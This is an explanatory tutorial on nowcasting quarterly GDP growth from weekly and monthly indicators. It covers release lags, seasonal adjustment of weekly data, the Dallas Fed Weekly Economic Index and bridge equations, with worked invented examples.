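# Mixed-frequency nowcasting: estimating a quarterly growth rate from weekly and monthly data

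## Estimating a growth rate before it is published

A nowcast is an estimate of a quantity for the current or just-ended period, made before the official figure comes out. The word combines "now" and "forecast", and economists took it from meteorology. In economics the target, the slow series that the forecaster wants to estimate, is usually the quarterly growth rate of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything an economy produces. Central banks are the main users, because they often have to set interest rates before the national accounts are published. To build a nowcast, a forecaster uses indicators, which are faster series, such as monthly retail sales or weekly claims for unemployment benefit, that come out earlier than GDP and tend to move with it.

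An ordinary statistical model requires one value of every variable for each period, but twenty years of data contain 80 quarterly growth rates, 240 values of a monthly indicator and about 1,040 of a weekly one. Mixed-frequency nowcasting is the collection of methods for estimating the quarterly rate despite this mismatch.

### Why GDP comes late

National statisticians assemble GDP from surveys, administrative records and company data, which take time to arrive. Tax records, among the most complete sources, can take years. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) therefore publishes three estimates for each quarter: an "advance" estimate about 30 days after the quarter ends, a second at about 60 days and a third at about 90. The first figure for quarterly world GDP takes longer, appearing 45 days after the quarter at best, according to Jardet and Meunier's *Nowcasting World GDP Growth with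 High-Frequency Data* (2020).

The first official figure is itself partly a nowcast, because much of the evidence is still missing at 30 days, mostly for the quarter's third month. According to BEA (2015), about 45% of the advance estimate rested on early survey results that were still open to revision, and roughly another 14% on past trends. By the third estimate, the share resting on early survey results had fallen to 17%. BEA has since closed one gap by adding an early report on the third month's trade, but services data remain slow. The Census Bureau scheduled its Quarterly Services Survey for the third quarter of 2026 to come out on 10 December, six weeks after BEA's advance estimate.

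The published growth rate is also revised. BEA (2026) calculates that the advance and third estimates differed by 0.52 percentage points on average between 2000 and 2024, though the gap has narrowed since 2014. The revision was larger for the third quarter of 2026, when growth went from 3.4% in the advance estimate to 4.3% in the second. BEA attributed the change mainly to new figures for investment and consumer spending in *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). A nowcast of 3.4% would have matched the estimate available in October but been nearly a point too low by the end of November, so a forecaster has to decide in advance which estimate to aim at.

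### One quarter, week by week

The publication lag is the time between the end of a period and the release of its figure. For October 2026, the lag was six days for the US jobs report and ten for consumer prices, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) calendar. It was 17 days for retail sales, and it will be 38 for the full trade figures if the Census Bureau keeps to its dates. Purchasing managers' indices, which summarise business surveys of orders and output, generally come out the day after the month ends.

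Weekly series are published within days. Each Thursday, the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas publishes an index that combines ten weekly and daily series into one number for the preceding week. Dallas Fed's *About the WEI* lists them: same-store retail sales, a consumer survey, new and continuing unemployment claims, temporary employment, tax withholding, steel output, electricity output, fuel sales and rail traffic. Combining them filters out some of the noise that makes any single weekly series hard to read. Good weekly data are scarce. Jardet and Meunier tested around 250 weekly series and kept 39. Many of the newer sources had too short a history (mobility data began only in 2020), and others, such as credit card records, were confidential or expensive.

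The fourth quarter of 2026 shows how these lags combine. Its weeks run from Thursday to Wednesday starting on 1 October, so week 2 ends on 14 October, week 7 on 18 November and week 13 on 30 December. BEA's *Release Schedule* lists the quarter's first official growth figure for 28 January 2027. The table gives the latest period that each series covers at the end of weeks 2, 7 and 13. The December entries are based on scheduled releases.

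| Series | End of week 2 (14 Oct) | End of week 7 (18 Nov) | End of week 13 (30 Dec) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth | 2nd quarter | 3rd quarter, advance estimate | 3rd quarter, third estimate |
| Retail sales | August | October | November |
| Housing starts | August | October | November |
| Durable goods orders | August | September | November |
| Trade in goods and services | August | September | October |
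| Dallas Fed weekly index | week ended 3 Oct | week ended 7 Nov | week ended 19 Dec |
| Days until first GDP estimate for the 4th quarter | 106 | 71 | 29 |

At the end of week 2, the forecaster has almost no data on the quarter itself. The weekly index covers only the first days of October, the monthly series in the table stop in August, and the newest GDP figure is for April to June. A nowcast made on this date therefore relies heavily on how the economy usually behaves. September retail sales came out the next morning, and the Federal Reserve published September industrial production the day after that in *Industrial Production and Capacity Utilization* (2026).

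Five weeks later, on 18 November, the October figures for jobs, consumer prices, retail sales and housing starts are all out, the last of them released that morning. These monthly series now cover one of the quarter's three months, and the weekly data run some way into November. BEA published third-quarter growth on 29 October, and the latest figure is the 3.4% in its *GDP (Advance Estimate), 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). BEA revised it to 4.3% on 25 November, so a later reconstruction of this nowcast that uses 4.3% includes a number that had not yet been published.

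By the end of week 13, monthly data for the first two months of the quarter are available. BLS scheduled November's jobs report for 4 December and its consumer prices for 10 December, and the Census Bureau scheduled retail sales for 16 December. The third estimate of third-quarter GDP is due on 23 December, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Calls for Probe After U.S. Q3 GDP Growth Revised to 4.3%* (2026). For December, the forecaster will have weekly data and little else. Some December data will still be missing after the GDP release, because BEA will publish the month's full trade figures on 4 February, a week after the advance estimate.

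The uneven last column of any such dataset is called the ragged edge, and its shape can change without notice. After the US government shutdown of October and November 2025, BEA (2025) cancelled the advance estimate for the third quarter of 2025. It released the fourth-quarter estimate on 20 February 2026 instead of 29 January (*GDP (Advance Estimate), 4th Quarter and Year 2025*, 2026). Housing starts for September 2025 came out on 9 January 2026, together with October's. In 2026 the September figure took 20 days to come out.

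### Three ways to quote growth

Quarter-on-quarter growth is the percentage change from one quarter to the next. Annualised growth is that change compounded over four quarters, or the growth over a full year if the quarter's pace held. Four-quarter growth compares a quarter with the same quarter a year earlier. BEA quotes most of its quarterly changes at annual rates, while most other countries report the plain quarterly change, so 2% growth reported in the US and 0.5% reported in the UK are about the same pace, as BloombergQuint points out.

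If *g* is quarter-on-quarter growth in per cent, then

annualised growth = 100 × [(1 + *g*/100)⁴ − 1].

Growth of 0.5% in a quarter is 2.0% at an annual rate, since 1.005⁴ = 1.0202. BEA's annualised 4.3% for the third quarter of 2026 is quarterly growth of 1.06%, since 1.043^(1/4) = 1.0106. Multiplying or dividing by four is roughly accurate only for small changes. A 9% fall in a quarter is a 31% fall at an annual rate, not 36%.

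The Dallas Fed's *Weekly Economic Index* (2026) reports four-quarter growth of 2.29% through the third quarter of 2026. This is lower than the 4.3% rate for the third quarter alone because the other three quarters were weaker on average. The index is on the four-quarter scale, so its reading of 3.36% for the week ended 21 November is comparable with the 2.29% and indicates an improvement. Comparing it with the 4.3% would wrongly suggest a slowdown.

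### Regression, lags and errors

A regression is an equation fitted to past data that relates one variable to others. With a single indicator *x* and a target *y*, it reads

*y*ₜ = *a* + *b* *x*ₜ + *e*ₜ,

where *t* counts the periods, *a* and *b* are fixed numbers called coefficients, and *e* is whatever the equation misses. The usual method, least squares, picks the *a* and *b* that make the sum of the squared misses as small as possible. To nowcast, the forecaster puts the newest *x* into the fitted equation and reads off *y*.

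A lag of a variable is its value from an earlier period, so last quarter's growth is the first lag of this quarter's. (This has nothing to do with the publication lag, which measures a delay in days or weeks.) An autoregressive model, or AR model, is a regression of the target on its own lags. In its simplest form,

*y*ₜ = *a* + *φ* *y*ₜ₋₁ + *e*ₜ.

With *a* = 0.3 and *φ* = 0.4, for instance, a quarter of 1.0% growth gives an estimate of 0.7% for the next. The model uses no indicators, so it is a natural benchmark that an equation with monthly and weekly data ought at least to beat. The same lagged value can also be included in a larger equation with the indicators, where it is called an AR term. On 14 October the forecaster does not yet have third-quarter growth, so they have to run the simple AR model twice, first to estimate the third quarter and then to estimate the fourth from that result.

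Forecasters score a model by its past errors, most commonly with the root mean squared error (RMSE), which is the square root of the average squared error. Suppose a model's errors for three quarters are 0.1, −0.2 and 0.3 percentage points. The squares are 0.01, 0.04 and 0.09, their mean is 0.047, and the RMSE is 0.22 points. Squaring gives large errors more weight, so a single crisis quarter can dominate the score.

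Relative MSE divides a model's mean squared error by that of a benchmark, so a value below 1 means the model is more accurate than the benchmark. If the benchmark is an AR model that missed the same three quarters by 0.2, −0.3 and 0.3, its mean squared error is 0.073 and the relative MSE is 0.64. Some papers divide the RMSEs instead, which gives the square root of the relative MSE, here 0.80. The same result is a 36% improvement on one measure and a 20% improvement on the other, so it matters which one a paper reports.

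Two single-equation methods regress quarterly growth on more frequent data. A bridge equation first converts the indicator to a quarterly series, by forecasting the quarter's missing months and averaging all three, and then regresses growth on that average. The Atlanta Fed's *GDPNow* (2026), a public nowcast of US growth, links monthly data to the components of GDP in this way. A MIDAS (mixed-data sampling) regression instead uses the individual monthly or weekly values directly, each with its own weight.

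### An invented quarter at the end of week 7

This example uses small made-up numbers so that both methods can be worked by hand. A forecaster is at the end of week 7 of a quarter, as on 18 November above. Last quarter's official growth rate was 0.5%, quarter-on-quarter and not annualised. The forecaster has one monthly indicator, in month-on-month growth rates, with a figure for only the first month of the current quarter.

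| Monthly indicator | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last quarter | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Current quarter | 0.6% | not yet published | not yet published |

There is also an invented weekly index of business conditions, on which 0 is average. The Philadelphia Fed's *Aruoba-Diebold-Scotti Business Conditions Index* is a real index of this type. It averages zero, with positive values for better-than-average conditions and negative values for worse, and it never fell below −2.0 in the recessions of 1990–91 and 2001. The invented index has its own scale, so those recession values don't help interpret it. It also comes out as each week ends, whereas a real one would appear several days later.

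| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly index | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.0 | −0.2 | −0.6 | −1.0 | −1.2 |

The two indicators point in different directions. The latest monthly figure, 0.6%, is the highest of the four. The weekly index stayed close to average in weeks 1 to 4, roughly the period that figure covers, and most of its fall came later, in weeks that have no monthly figure yet. The fall could be the start of a bad quarter or a few weeks of noise, and the nowcast will depend on how much weight the equation gives to each series.

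## Preparing weekly and monthly series

In the invented quarter, the monthly indicator was already a growth rate and the weekly index already averaged zero. Real series come in dollars, tonnes or numbers of claims, have seasonal patterns such as a Christmas peak, and end on different dates. Before fitting an equation, a forecaster chooses the series, converts them to stable growth rates, removes the seasonal pattern, matches the weeks to the calendar and deals with the missing values at the end of each series.

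### Choosing the indicators

A useful indicator comes out early, has a long history and moves with the target. Jardet and Meunier screened more than 500 monthly series for these qualities and for whether enough countries published them, and kept 151. They left out 2020 when measuring how closely each series tracked world growth, because a collapse that large can make almost any series look like a good predictor. Weekly series also had to appear by the end of the following week.

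Surveys are usually published first. Purchasing managers report whether orders or output rose or fell, so their indices measure how widespread a change is and only indirectly how large it is. Activity data, such as retail sales, industrial production and unemployment claims, are closer to what GDP measures, but the monthly series are published later and agencies revise them. Financial prices, such as share indices and exchange rates, are available daily, have long histories and are not revised. They also move with investors' expectations about later years, so they are a noisy guide to the current quarter. Jardet and Meunier combined weekly financial and activity data, and late in the quarter their errors were smaller than with financial prices alone.

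Choosing series because they moved a lot in the last crisis will bias the indicator. In *Measuring Real Activity Using a Weekly Economic Index*, Lewis, Mertens and colleagues (2020) explain how they built the index that the Dallas Fed now publishes. They left out air traffic, box office sales and restaurant reservations, partly because the histories were short and partly because lockdowns hit these industries hardest, so including them would have made the index too pessimistic. They also rejected card spending because the coverage of data from individual firms had changed over time.

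### Making a series stationary

A series is stationary if its average and the typical size of its swings stay the same over time. Retail sales in dollars are not stationary, because they grow with population and prices. Two series that both trend upwards are correlated even if they are unrelated, so a regression on their levels can show a link that doesn't exist.

The usual remedy is to use growth rates or log changes. The log change from one period to the next is 100 × ln(*x*ₜ/*x*ₜ₋₁). For small movements it is almost the same as the percentage change (a 2% rise is a log change of 1.98), but for large ones the two differ widely. A thirty-fold rise is 2,900% as a percentage change and 340 as a log change. Unemployment claims rose on roughly this scale in 2020, and when Lewis and colleagues recalculated their index with percentage changes, the index fell about four times as far. Log changes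 are therefore safer for series that can rise many times over. Survey indices that already fluctuate around a fixed value can stay as they are.

Spending data also include inflation, which the forecaster has to remove if the target is real growth. Mollins and Lumb (2024), in *Seasonal Adjustment of Weekly Data*, seasonally adjusted card spending and consumer prices separately before dividing spending by prices, to avoid mixing the two seasonal patterns. Dividing first and adjusting afterward gave similar values.

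### Removing the seasons from weekly data

Statistical agencies seasonally adjust most monthly and quarterly series with a program called X-13ARIMA-SEATS. It estimates what is normal for a December by averaging over neighbouring Decembers, which requires a fixed number of periods in each year, 12 or 4. A year has 52 weeks and one day, or two days in a leap year, so the same week number covers different dates from one year to the next. Holidays can also fall in different weeks each year. With weeks that end on Saturday, Thanksgiving falls in week 47 or 48 and Easter anywhere from week 12 to week 18 (Evans, Monsell and Sverchkov, 2021, *Review of Available Programs for Seasonal Adjustment of Weekly Data*).

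Patterns within the month also distort weekly figures, because the first full week starts on different dates in different months. In *boiwsa*, an article about a program for seasonally adjusting weekly data, Ginker (2025) constructs a daily series that falls in a straight line from 100 to 0 over every month. In a 30-day month, the first full week averages about 90 if it runs from the 1st to the 7th, but about 69 if it runs from the 7th to the 13th. Some months therefore appear to start much more strongly than others in the weekly figures, even though the daily pattern is the same every month.

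Several methods can seasonally adjust weekly data even though a year isn't a whole number of weeks. MoveReg, which BLS has used for unemployment claims since 2002, fits sine and cosine waves to the day of the year on which each week ends, so it doesn't need every year to have the same number of weeks. The fractional airline model treats the year as about 52.18 weeks long by comparing each week with a weighted average of the values 52 weeks earlier (82%) and 53 weeks earlier (18%). Mollins and Lumb compared both with Prophet, a forecasting tool from Meta, and MSTL, a smoothing method, on 32 series of Canadian card spending from January 2017 to April 2023. They tested each adjusted series for a remaining yearly pattern and measured how closely its monthly average matched the X-13 adjustment of monthly data.

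| Method | Series with a seasonal pattern left | Series where it came closest to monthly X-13 |
|---|---|---|
| Prophet | 1 | 9 |
| MoveReg | 4 | 15 |
| Fractional airline model | 6 | 6 |
| MSTL | 7 | 2 |

Prophet failed only once, but this is less impressive because Mollins and Lumb chose its settings with the same test they used to grade it. They could also still see seasonal patterns in some of the charts. The pandemic takes up a large part of the six-year sample, and afterward MoveReg treated part of the 2020 collapse as a normal spring pattern in some series. Mollins and Lumb advise running more than one method and looking at the results, which is practical for ten series but much less so for a hundred.

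The most common shortcut is year-on-year growth, the change from the same week a year earlier. In this test it removed the seasonal pattern about as well as the specialised programs, leaving traces in five series. However, it doesn't correct for moving holidays, and it uses up the first year of data, a large share of a short series.

The worst fault of year-on-year growth is the base effect. Suppose a weekly index stands at 100, drops to 80 for five weeks in spring, then returns to 100 and stays there. Year-on-year growth is −20% in those five weeks and 0% afterwards, until the next spring, when it is +25% for five weeks even though the index is still at 100. The Dallas Fed index jumped in April 2021 mostly for this reason. Until June 2022, the bank also published a measure that compared activity with February 2020. An equation that uses year-on-year growth to estimate quarterly growth would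 give too high an estimate during such a jump.

Jardet and Meunier avoided this with a two-step method. They first took the average weekly change over the latest four weeks,

*z*ₜ = (*w*ₜ + *w*ₜ₋₁ + *w*ₜ₋₂ + *w*ₜ₋₃)/4,

where *w* is the percentage change from one week to the next. They then regressed *z* on twelve month dummies, variables that equal 1 in one calendar month and 0 in all the others, and kept the residual, the part that the regression leaves unexplained. Each dummy's coefficient is simply the average of *z* in that month. If card spending rises by 2.0%, 1.0%, −1.5% and 2.5% in four December weeks, *z* is 1.0%. If *z* averages 0.6% in past Decembers, the adjusted figure is 0.4%.

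In the example of the spring collapse, *z* is −5% for four weeks after the fall, +6.25% for four weeks after the recovery, and zero the next spring. But with ten years of data, a single March that averages −5% lowers the March coefficient by half a point, which makes every later March look half a point too strong. Monthly dummies also can't adjust for a holiday that moves between months, such as Easter. This method is still the better simple one for a quarterly growth target, while year-on-year growth suits a four-quarter target, because the base effect is then on both sides of the equation.

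### Fitting weeks into months and quarters

The Dallas Fed's weeks run from Sunday to Saturday. October 2026 began on a Thursday, so the week that ended on 3 October had four days in September and three in October. The simplest rule is to assign each week to the month in which it ends. October 2026 then has five weeks, and November and December have four each. Under this rule a quarter usually has 13 weeks but sometimes 14, and a first quarter of 90 days can have as few as 12.

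Lewis and colleagues instead assign each day the value for its week and average over the days of the month or quarter. If the index was 1.0 in the week that ended on 3 October and 2.0 in each of the next four weeks, the October average is (3 × 1.0 + 28 × 2.0)/31 = 1.90. A plain average of the five weeks is 1.80, because it gives the first week the same weight as the others, although only three of its days fall in October.

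Averages like these are enough for a bridge equation. An equation with a separate weight for each week needs the same number of weeks in every quarter. One common way to get this is to count 13 weeks from the first day of the quarter, as in the calendar for the fourth quarter of 2026 above, which leaves out 31 December. Another is to cut each month into four "pseudo-weeks" that start on the 1st, 8th, 15th and 22nd, the last being seven to ten days long. Lewis and colleagues used pseudo-weeks for monthly industrial production. They always cover the same days of the month, so they also avoid Ginker's problem, but a forecaster needs daily data to calculate them exactly.

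### Filling the ragged edge

On 1 December 2026, a forecaster had purchasing managers' surveys for November, retail sales for October and trade data for September. The numbers below are invented, with 0 as each series' average.

| Series | August | September | October | November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.1 | −0.5 |
| Retail sales | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 | – |
| Exports | 0.6 | 0.2 | – | – |

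Throwing away every month with a gap would leave September as the last usable row and waste the survey's fall. Vertical realignment keeps all the data by moving each series forward until its last value counts as current. If series *i* is *k* months behind, then

x̃*ᵢ*,*ₜ* = *xᵢ*,*ₜ₋ₖ*.

The November row becomes −0.5, 0.4 and 0.2, and the October row becomes 0.1, 0.1 and 0.6. The forecaster applies the same shift to the whole history, so for every past month the equation uses retail sales from one month earlier and exports from two months earlier, just as it does now. Jardet and Meunier used this method for their monthly data.

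The drawback is that the shift depends on the release calendar. When October's trade figures come out on 8 December, exports are only one month behind, so every past value moves by a month and the correlations between the series change. Marcellino and Schumacher (2007), in *Factor-MIDAS for Now- and Forecasting with Ragged-Edge Data*, warn that a model re-estimated several times a month will keep changing for this reason alone. Delayed releases make the problem worse. After the 2025 shutdown, housing starts at one point lagged by three months instead of the usual one.

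The second method forecasts the missing values of each series from its own past, as *Nowcasting using regression on signatures* (2023) describes for bridge equations. Suppose an AR model for retail sales and exports predicts half of the previous month's value. The forecasts are then 0.2 for retail sales in November, and 0.1 and 0.05 for exports in October and November. All the series now run through November, but the forecasts don't use the survey, which is the only evidence about that month. They also drift towards the average as the gap gets longer, so the method tends to miss turning points. In addition, the equation treats the filled values as real data.

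State-space smoothing uses all the series at once. It assumes that the economy has an unobserved state that changes gradually from month to month, and that each series is a noisy measurement of that state. The Kalman filter predicts the next state, then corrects the prediction using whichever figures have arrived, giving more weight to the more reliable series. If a figure is missing, the filter skips that correction. The smoother then uses later data to revise the estimates for earlier months. As a much simplified example, suppose that a survey reading of −0.5 usually goes with retail sales of −0.2, and that this evidence is as reliable as the AR forecast of 0.2. The estimate for November is then halfway between them, at 0.0.

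This is the most sensible of the three estimates, but its method needs the most assumptions. It assumes linear relationships, and the forecaster has to specify how the state evolves. When Lewis and colleagues tried a model of this type for their index, the result depended on how many lags they included.

The choice of method may matter little. Marcellino and Schumacher nowcast German GDP from about a hundred monthly indicators and found little difference in accuracy between realignment, the Kalman smoother and a third method, which repeatedly fills the gaps from the series' common movement until the values settle. All three generally did better than quarterly models that ignored the newest months. The data end before the 2008 crisis, so the results are weak evidence for periods when release dates or the economy behave abnormally. Realignment is a reasonable default when the release calendar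 is regular, but a forecaster who expects delays has good reason to use one of the other methods.

### How the Weekly Economic Index is built

The Weekly Economic Index applies most of these steps to ten series. The table gives the delays and weights that Lewis and colleagues published in 2020.

| Series | Days after the week ends | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Same-store retail sales | 3 | 0.28 |
| Consumer confidence | 0 | 0.23 |
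| New unemployment claims | 5 | −0.37 |
| Continuing unemployment claims | 12 | −0.41 |
| Temporary staffing | 10 | 0.40 |
| Tax withholding | 5 | 0.30 |
| Steel production | 2 | 0.36 |
| Fuel sales | 4 | 0.22 |
| Rail traffic | 4 | 0.34 |
| Electricity output | 4 | 0.12 |

(Lewis and colleagues print the last two weights the other way round in their appendix, so one of the two tables has a mistake.)

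Retail sales and tax withholding already come as year-on-year changes, and the other eight series are converted to 52-week log changes. The average of each series is then subtracted, and the result is divided by the series' standard deviation, a measure of how much it typically varies, so that volatile series don't dominate. The weights come from the first principal component, the weighted sum that accounts for as much as possible of the ten series' combined variation. It accounted for about 55% of that variation from January 2008 to February 2020. Claims have negative weights because they rise when the economy weakens.

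The last step gives the sum a meaningful unit. Lewis and colleagues regressed four-quarter GDP growth on the quarterly average of the raw index,

four-quarter growth = *α* + *γ* × raw index + error,

and applied the fitted *α* and *γ* to every week. For example, take a week in which new claims are one standard deviation above average, steel is 0.5 below, retail sales are 0.2 above and everything else is average. The raw index is −0.37 − 0.18 + 0.06 = −0.49. With invented values of 2.0 for *α* and 0.8 for *γ*, the published index would be 1.6%. Four-quarter growth is the natural scale because the inputs are 52-week changes.

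The index also has a ragged edge, because continuing claims arrive 12 days after the week ends. Lewis and colleagues estimate the latest value by regressing the complete index on its two previous values and whichever series are available. Between 2008 and February 2020, the estimate after five days had an RMSE of 0.10 points relative to the final one. From late March to early August 2020, the RMSE rose to 0.48 points. The Dallas Fed now replaces each Thursday's first estimate with a final one a week later, and re-estimates the weights every January and July.

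The index seems robust to the choice of series. A version using only five series, all publicly available, had a correlation of 0.97 with the full index. The weights depend more on the sample period. With data from 2015 to February 2020, the weight on retail sales is close to zero and the component accounts for only 30% of the variation, against 62% for 2008 to 2014. The common movement is much easier to see when the sample includes a recession.

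From 2010 to 2019, the index's quarterly average had an RMSE of 0.70 percentage points against the latest figures for four-quarter GDP growth, compared with 0.56 for BEA's advance estimate. The gap is small, but the comparison favours the index because Lewis and colleagues estimated its weights on data that include those years.

The index is much less accurate for growth in a single quarter than for growth over four quarters. Four-quarter growth is roughly the average of four annualised quarterly rates, so with the other three fixed, an error of 0.5 points in the average becomes an error of about 2 points in the newest quarter. The index's RMSE for annualised quarterly growth was about 2.3 points, compared with 1.33 for the advance estimate. In 2019, the simplest conversion from the index to quarterly growth implied that GDP was shrinking in all four quarters, when it was growing at annual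 rates of 1.5% to 2.9%. This happened mainly because the published growth rates for earlier quarters were too high at the time, which left too little growth for the newest quarter.

The spring of 2020 was a fairer test, because Lewis and colleagues had fixed the weights beforehand. Sixteen days after the second quarter ended, the index implied an annualised fall of 33.1%, and BEA's advance estimate two weeks later was a fall of 32.9%. Lewis and colleagues reported weaker performance after that in the version they published in 2022. A quarter in which almost every series collapsed together is the easiest case for an index of common movement, so the results for 2010 to 2019 are a better guide to its accuracy in ordinary times.

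## Building a bridge equation

A bridge equation regresses GDP growth on the quarterly average of a faster series, as did the last step in building the Weekly Economic Index. A forecaster in week 7 of the quarter doesn't yet have the full average, so the method adds a second equation to forecast the missing months.

*A Survey of Econometric Methods for Mixed-Frequency Data* (Foroni and Marcellino, 2013) points out that a bridge equation is not a causal model. A forecaster includes car sales because the figures come out early and usually move with GDP, whatever the reason for the link.

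### The two equations

The quarterly equation is

*y*ₜ = *β*₀ + *λ* *y*ₜ₋₁ + *β* *X*ₜ + *e*ₜ,

where *y* is GDP growth, *y*ₜ₋₁ is the AR term and *X* is the indicator's growth over the whole quarter. The monthly equation is an AR model of the indicator,

*x*ₘ = *α*₀ + *α*₁ *x*ₘ₋₁ + *u*ₘ,

where *x* is the indicator's growth in month *m* and *u* is the monthly error. The procedure has five steps:

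1. Convert the indicator's monthly history to quarters and fit the quarterly equation by least squares.
2. Fit the monthly equation on every month published so far, including those in the current quarter.
3. Run the monthly equation forward to fill the quarter's missing months.
4. Combine the published and forecast months into one quarterly figure, *X*.
5. Put *X* and last quarter's GDP growth into the quarterly equation.

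This is an iterated forecast because each forecast month is the input for the next. The results then go into the GDP equation.

Both equations can have more lags. Schumacher (2014), in *MIDAS and bridge equations*, allowed up to twelve in the monthly equation and up to four quarterly lags of the indicator. He chose the number of lags with the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalises each extra coefficient.

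Early in the quarter, before last quarter's growth is published, the forecaster has to nowcast it first, as with the simple AR model. The AR term may not improve accuracy much. Coverdale's *Nowcast*, a paper about a bridge-equation program, tested an equation with four monthly indicators on US growth since 2012. The RMSE was 0.95 points with the AR term and 0.97 without it.

### From months to quarters

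How to combine the months depends on what the series measures. A flow, such as retail sales, is an amount that builds up over time, so its quarterly figure is the sum of the three months. Averaging the months gives the same *X*, because the sum and the average grow at the same rate. A stock, such as outstanding bank loans, is a level at a moment. For a stock, Foroni and Marcellino average the three months, while Schumacher takes the last month. Survey indices are usually averaged.

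This step also has to account for prices. Portugal's monthly trade figures are in current prices, but the GDP accounts measure volumes. *Nowcasting the Portuguese GDP with Monthly Data* (2022) therefore uses an extra regression to estimate quarterly export volumes from the averaged monthly values, an export price index and the oil price.

Monthly growth rates need a different rule, because neither their sum nor their average is the growth of the quarter. Let *L*₁, *L*₂ and *L*₃ be the indicator's levels in the three months of this quarter, and *K*₁, *K*₂ and *K*₃ its levels in the three months of last quarter. Quarterly growth compares the average of the *L*s with the average of the *K*s. If the months are not far apart, the log of an average is close to the average of the logs, so

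*X* ≈ 100 × [(ln *L*₃ − ln *K*₃) + (ln *L*₂ − ln *K*₂) + (ln *L*₁ − ln *K*₁)]/3.

Each bracket is a change over three months, and therefore the sum of three monthly growth rates. Write *x*₁, *x*₂ and *x*₃ for the growth rates of this quarter's months and *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃ for those of last quarter. The three brackets are then

- *x*₃ + *x*₂ + *x*₁
- *x*₂ + *x*₁ + *p*₃
- *x*₁ + *p*₃ + *p*₂

and adding them up gives

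*X* ≈ (*x*₃ + 2*x*₂ + 3*x*₁ + 2*p*₃ + *p*₂)/3.

These are the 1-2-3-2-1 weights, which *Temporal Disaggregation of GDP* (2025) derives in the same way, following Mariano and Murasawa. Growth in month 1 has the largest weight because it raises the level of all three months, whereas growth in month 3 raises only one. Growth in the last two months of the previous quarter also counts, because it raises this quarter's level more than last quarter's. Growth in the first month of last quarter raises both quarters equally, so it drops out.

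Schumacher prints the weights without dividing by 3. This doesn't change the nowcast as long as the forecaster uses the same version throughout, because *β* becomes a third as large.

The approximation works well in ordinary times but poorly in a collapse. Suppose a monthly indicator is flat for a quarter, then over the next three months falls 30%, falls another 20% and rises 50%. Its quarterly average drops by 30%, but the formula gives a drop of 26.7%. If the levels are available, the forecaster can avoid this error by extending them with the forecast growth rates, adding up the months in each quarter and calculating growth from the totals.

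### The invented quarter

Last quarter's GDP growth was 0.5%. The indicator grew by 0.3% and 0.2% in the last two months of that quarter and by 0.6% in month 1 of this one. Suppose least squares has given these two equations:

monthly: *x*ₘ = 0.1 + 0.5 *x*ₘ₋₁

quarterly: *y*ₜ = 0.1 + 0.2 *y*ₜ₋₁ + 0.3 *X*ₜ

The forecast for month 2 is 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.4, and for month 3 it is 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.3. The indicator's quarterly growth is

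*X* = (0.3 + 2 × 0.4 + 3 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.2 + 0.3)/3 = 3.6/3 = 1.2,

and the nowcast is

*y* = 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 1.2 = 0.56%.

Suppose month 2 comes out at −0.2 instead of the expected 0.4. The forecast for month 3 drops to 0.1 + 0.5 × (−0.2) = 0.0, *X* falls to 2.1/3 = 0.7, and the nowcast falls to 0.41%. The table also shows the nowcast the same equations would have given before the month 1 figure came out. Asterisks mark forecast months.

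| Published so far | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | *X* | Nowcast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No month of this quarter | 0.2* | 0.2* | 0.2* | 0.63 | 0.39% |
| Month 1 | 0.6 | 0.4* | 0.3* | 1.20 | 0.56% |
| Months 1 and 2 | 0.6 | −0.2 | 0.0* | 0.70 | 0.41% |

A release changes the nowcast only if it differs from its forecast, and this difference is called the surprise. Month 2 was 0.6 points lower than forecast. Each point of surprise in that month changes the nowcast by 0.3 × (2 + 0.5)/3 = 0.25 points, where 2 is the month's own weight and 0.5 is its effect on the forecast for month 3. The nowcast therefore changes by −0.6 × 0.25 = −0.15 points. By the same calculation, a point of surprise changes the nowcast by 0.425 points in month 1 and 0.10 points in month 3, so a surprise in month 1 has about four times the effect of an equal surprise in month 3.

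### Why central banks use it

Least squares gives the coefficients from an exact formula, and a forecaster can run both equations in a spreadsheet. The European Central Bank (ECB) kept bridge equations when it rebuilt its short-term forecasting models because they are easy to estimate, interpret and communicate. Eraslan, Fabbri and Saiz (2025), in *Short-term forecasting of euro area economic activity in an uncertain world*, also report that bridge equations were more accurate than the alternatives. The new quarterly equations contain output in industry, services and construction, and more elaborate models forecast each of these from a small set of indicators.

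The ECB updates its nowcast every two weeks and attributes each change to the releases behind it. For the third quarter of 2025, its estimate of euro area growth stayed between 0.2% and 0.3% for months. It rose in mid-September, mainly because statisticians had revised past industrial production figures, then slipped just below 0.2% in mid-October after weak industrial production and services data. That was close to the first official figure on 30 October.

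Linzenich and Meunier call this breakdown a news decomposition in *Nowcasting made easier*. An economist can use it to tell a rate-setting committee that the nowcast fell by 0.15 points because one series came in 0.6 points below its forecast. It explains only why the model's estimate changed. A weak figure can be a positive surprise if the model had forecast a worse one.

Bridge equations are also practical where data and staff are limited. At the National Bank of Rwanda, Manishimwe and Mikebanyi fitted one equation per indicator and averaged the results (*Nowcasting the Real GDP Growth of Rwanda*, 2022). The averaged results had lower errors than the bank's existing models from early 2019 to early 2022. But that period covers only 13 quarters, several of them in the pandemic, and they kept the indicators with the lowest errors.

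### How it goes wrong

A bridge nowcast can be inaccurate because the equation is wrong, monthly data are missing or the data are later revised. Diron (2008), in *Short-term forecasts of euro area real GDP growth*, separates forecast errors into these three sources.

Missing months matter most early in the quarter. In the example, before the first release, the monthly model forecasts 0.2 for every month, which is the indicator's long-run average (0.1/(1 − 0.5)). At that point the nowcast contains no information about the quarter. If the monthly model typically misses by 0.4 points, the missing months add an error of about 0.20 points to the nowcast before month 1 is out, 0.11 after month 1 and 0.04 after month 2. If the quarterly equation typically misses by 0.30 even with complete data, the total error falls from 0.36 to 0.32 and then 0.30. A standard error taken from the quarterly equation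 alone would be 0.30 at every date, which is too small early in the quarter.

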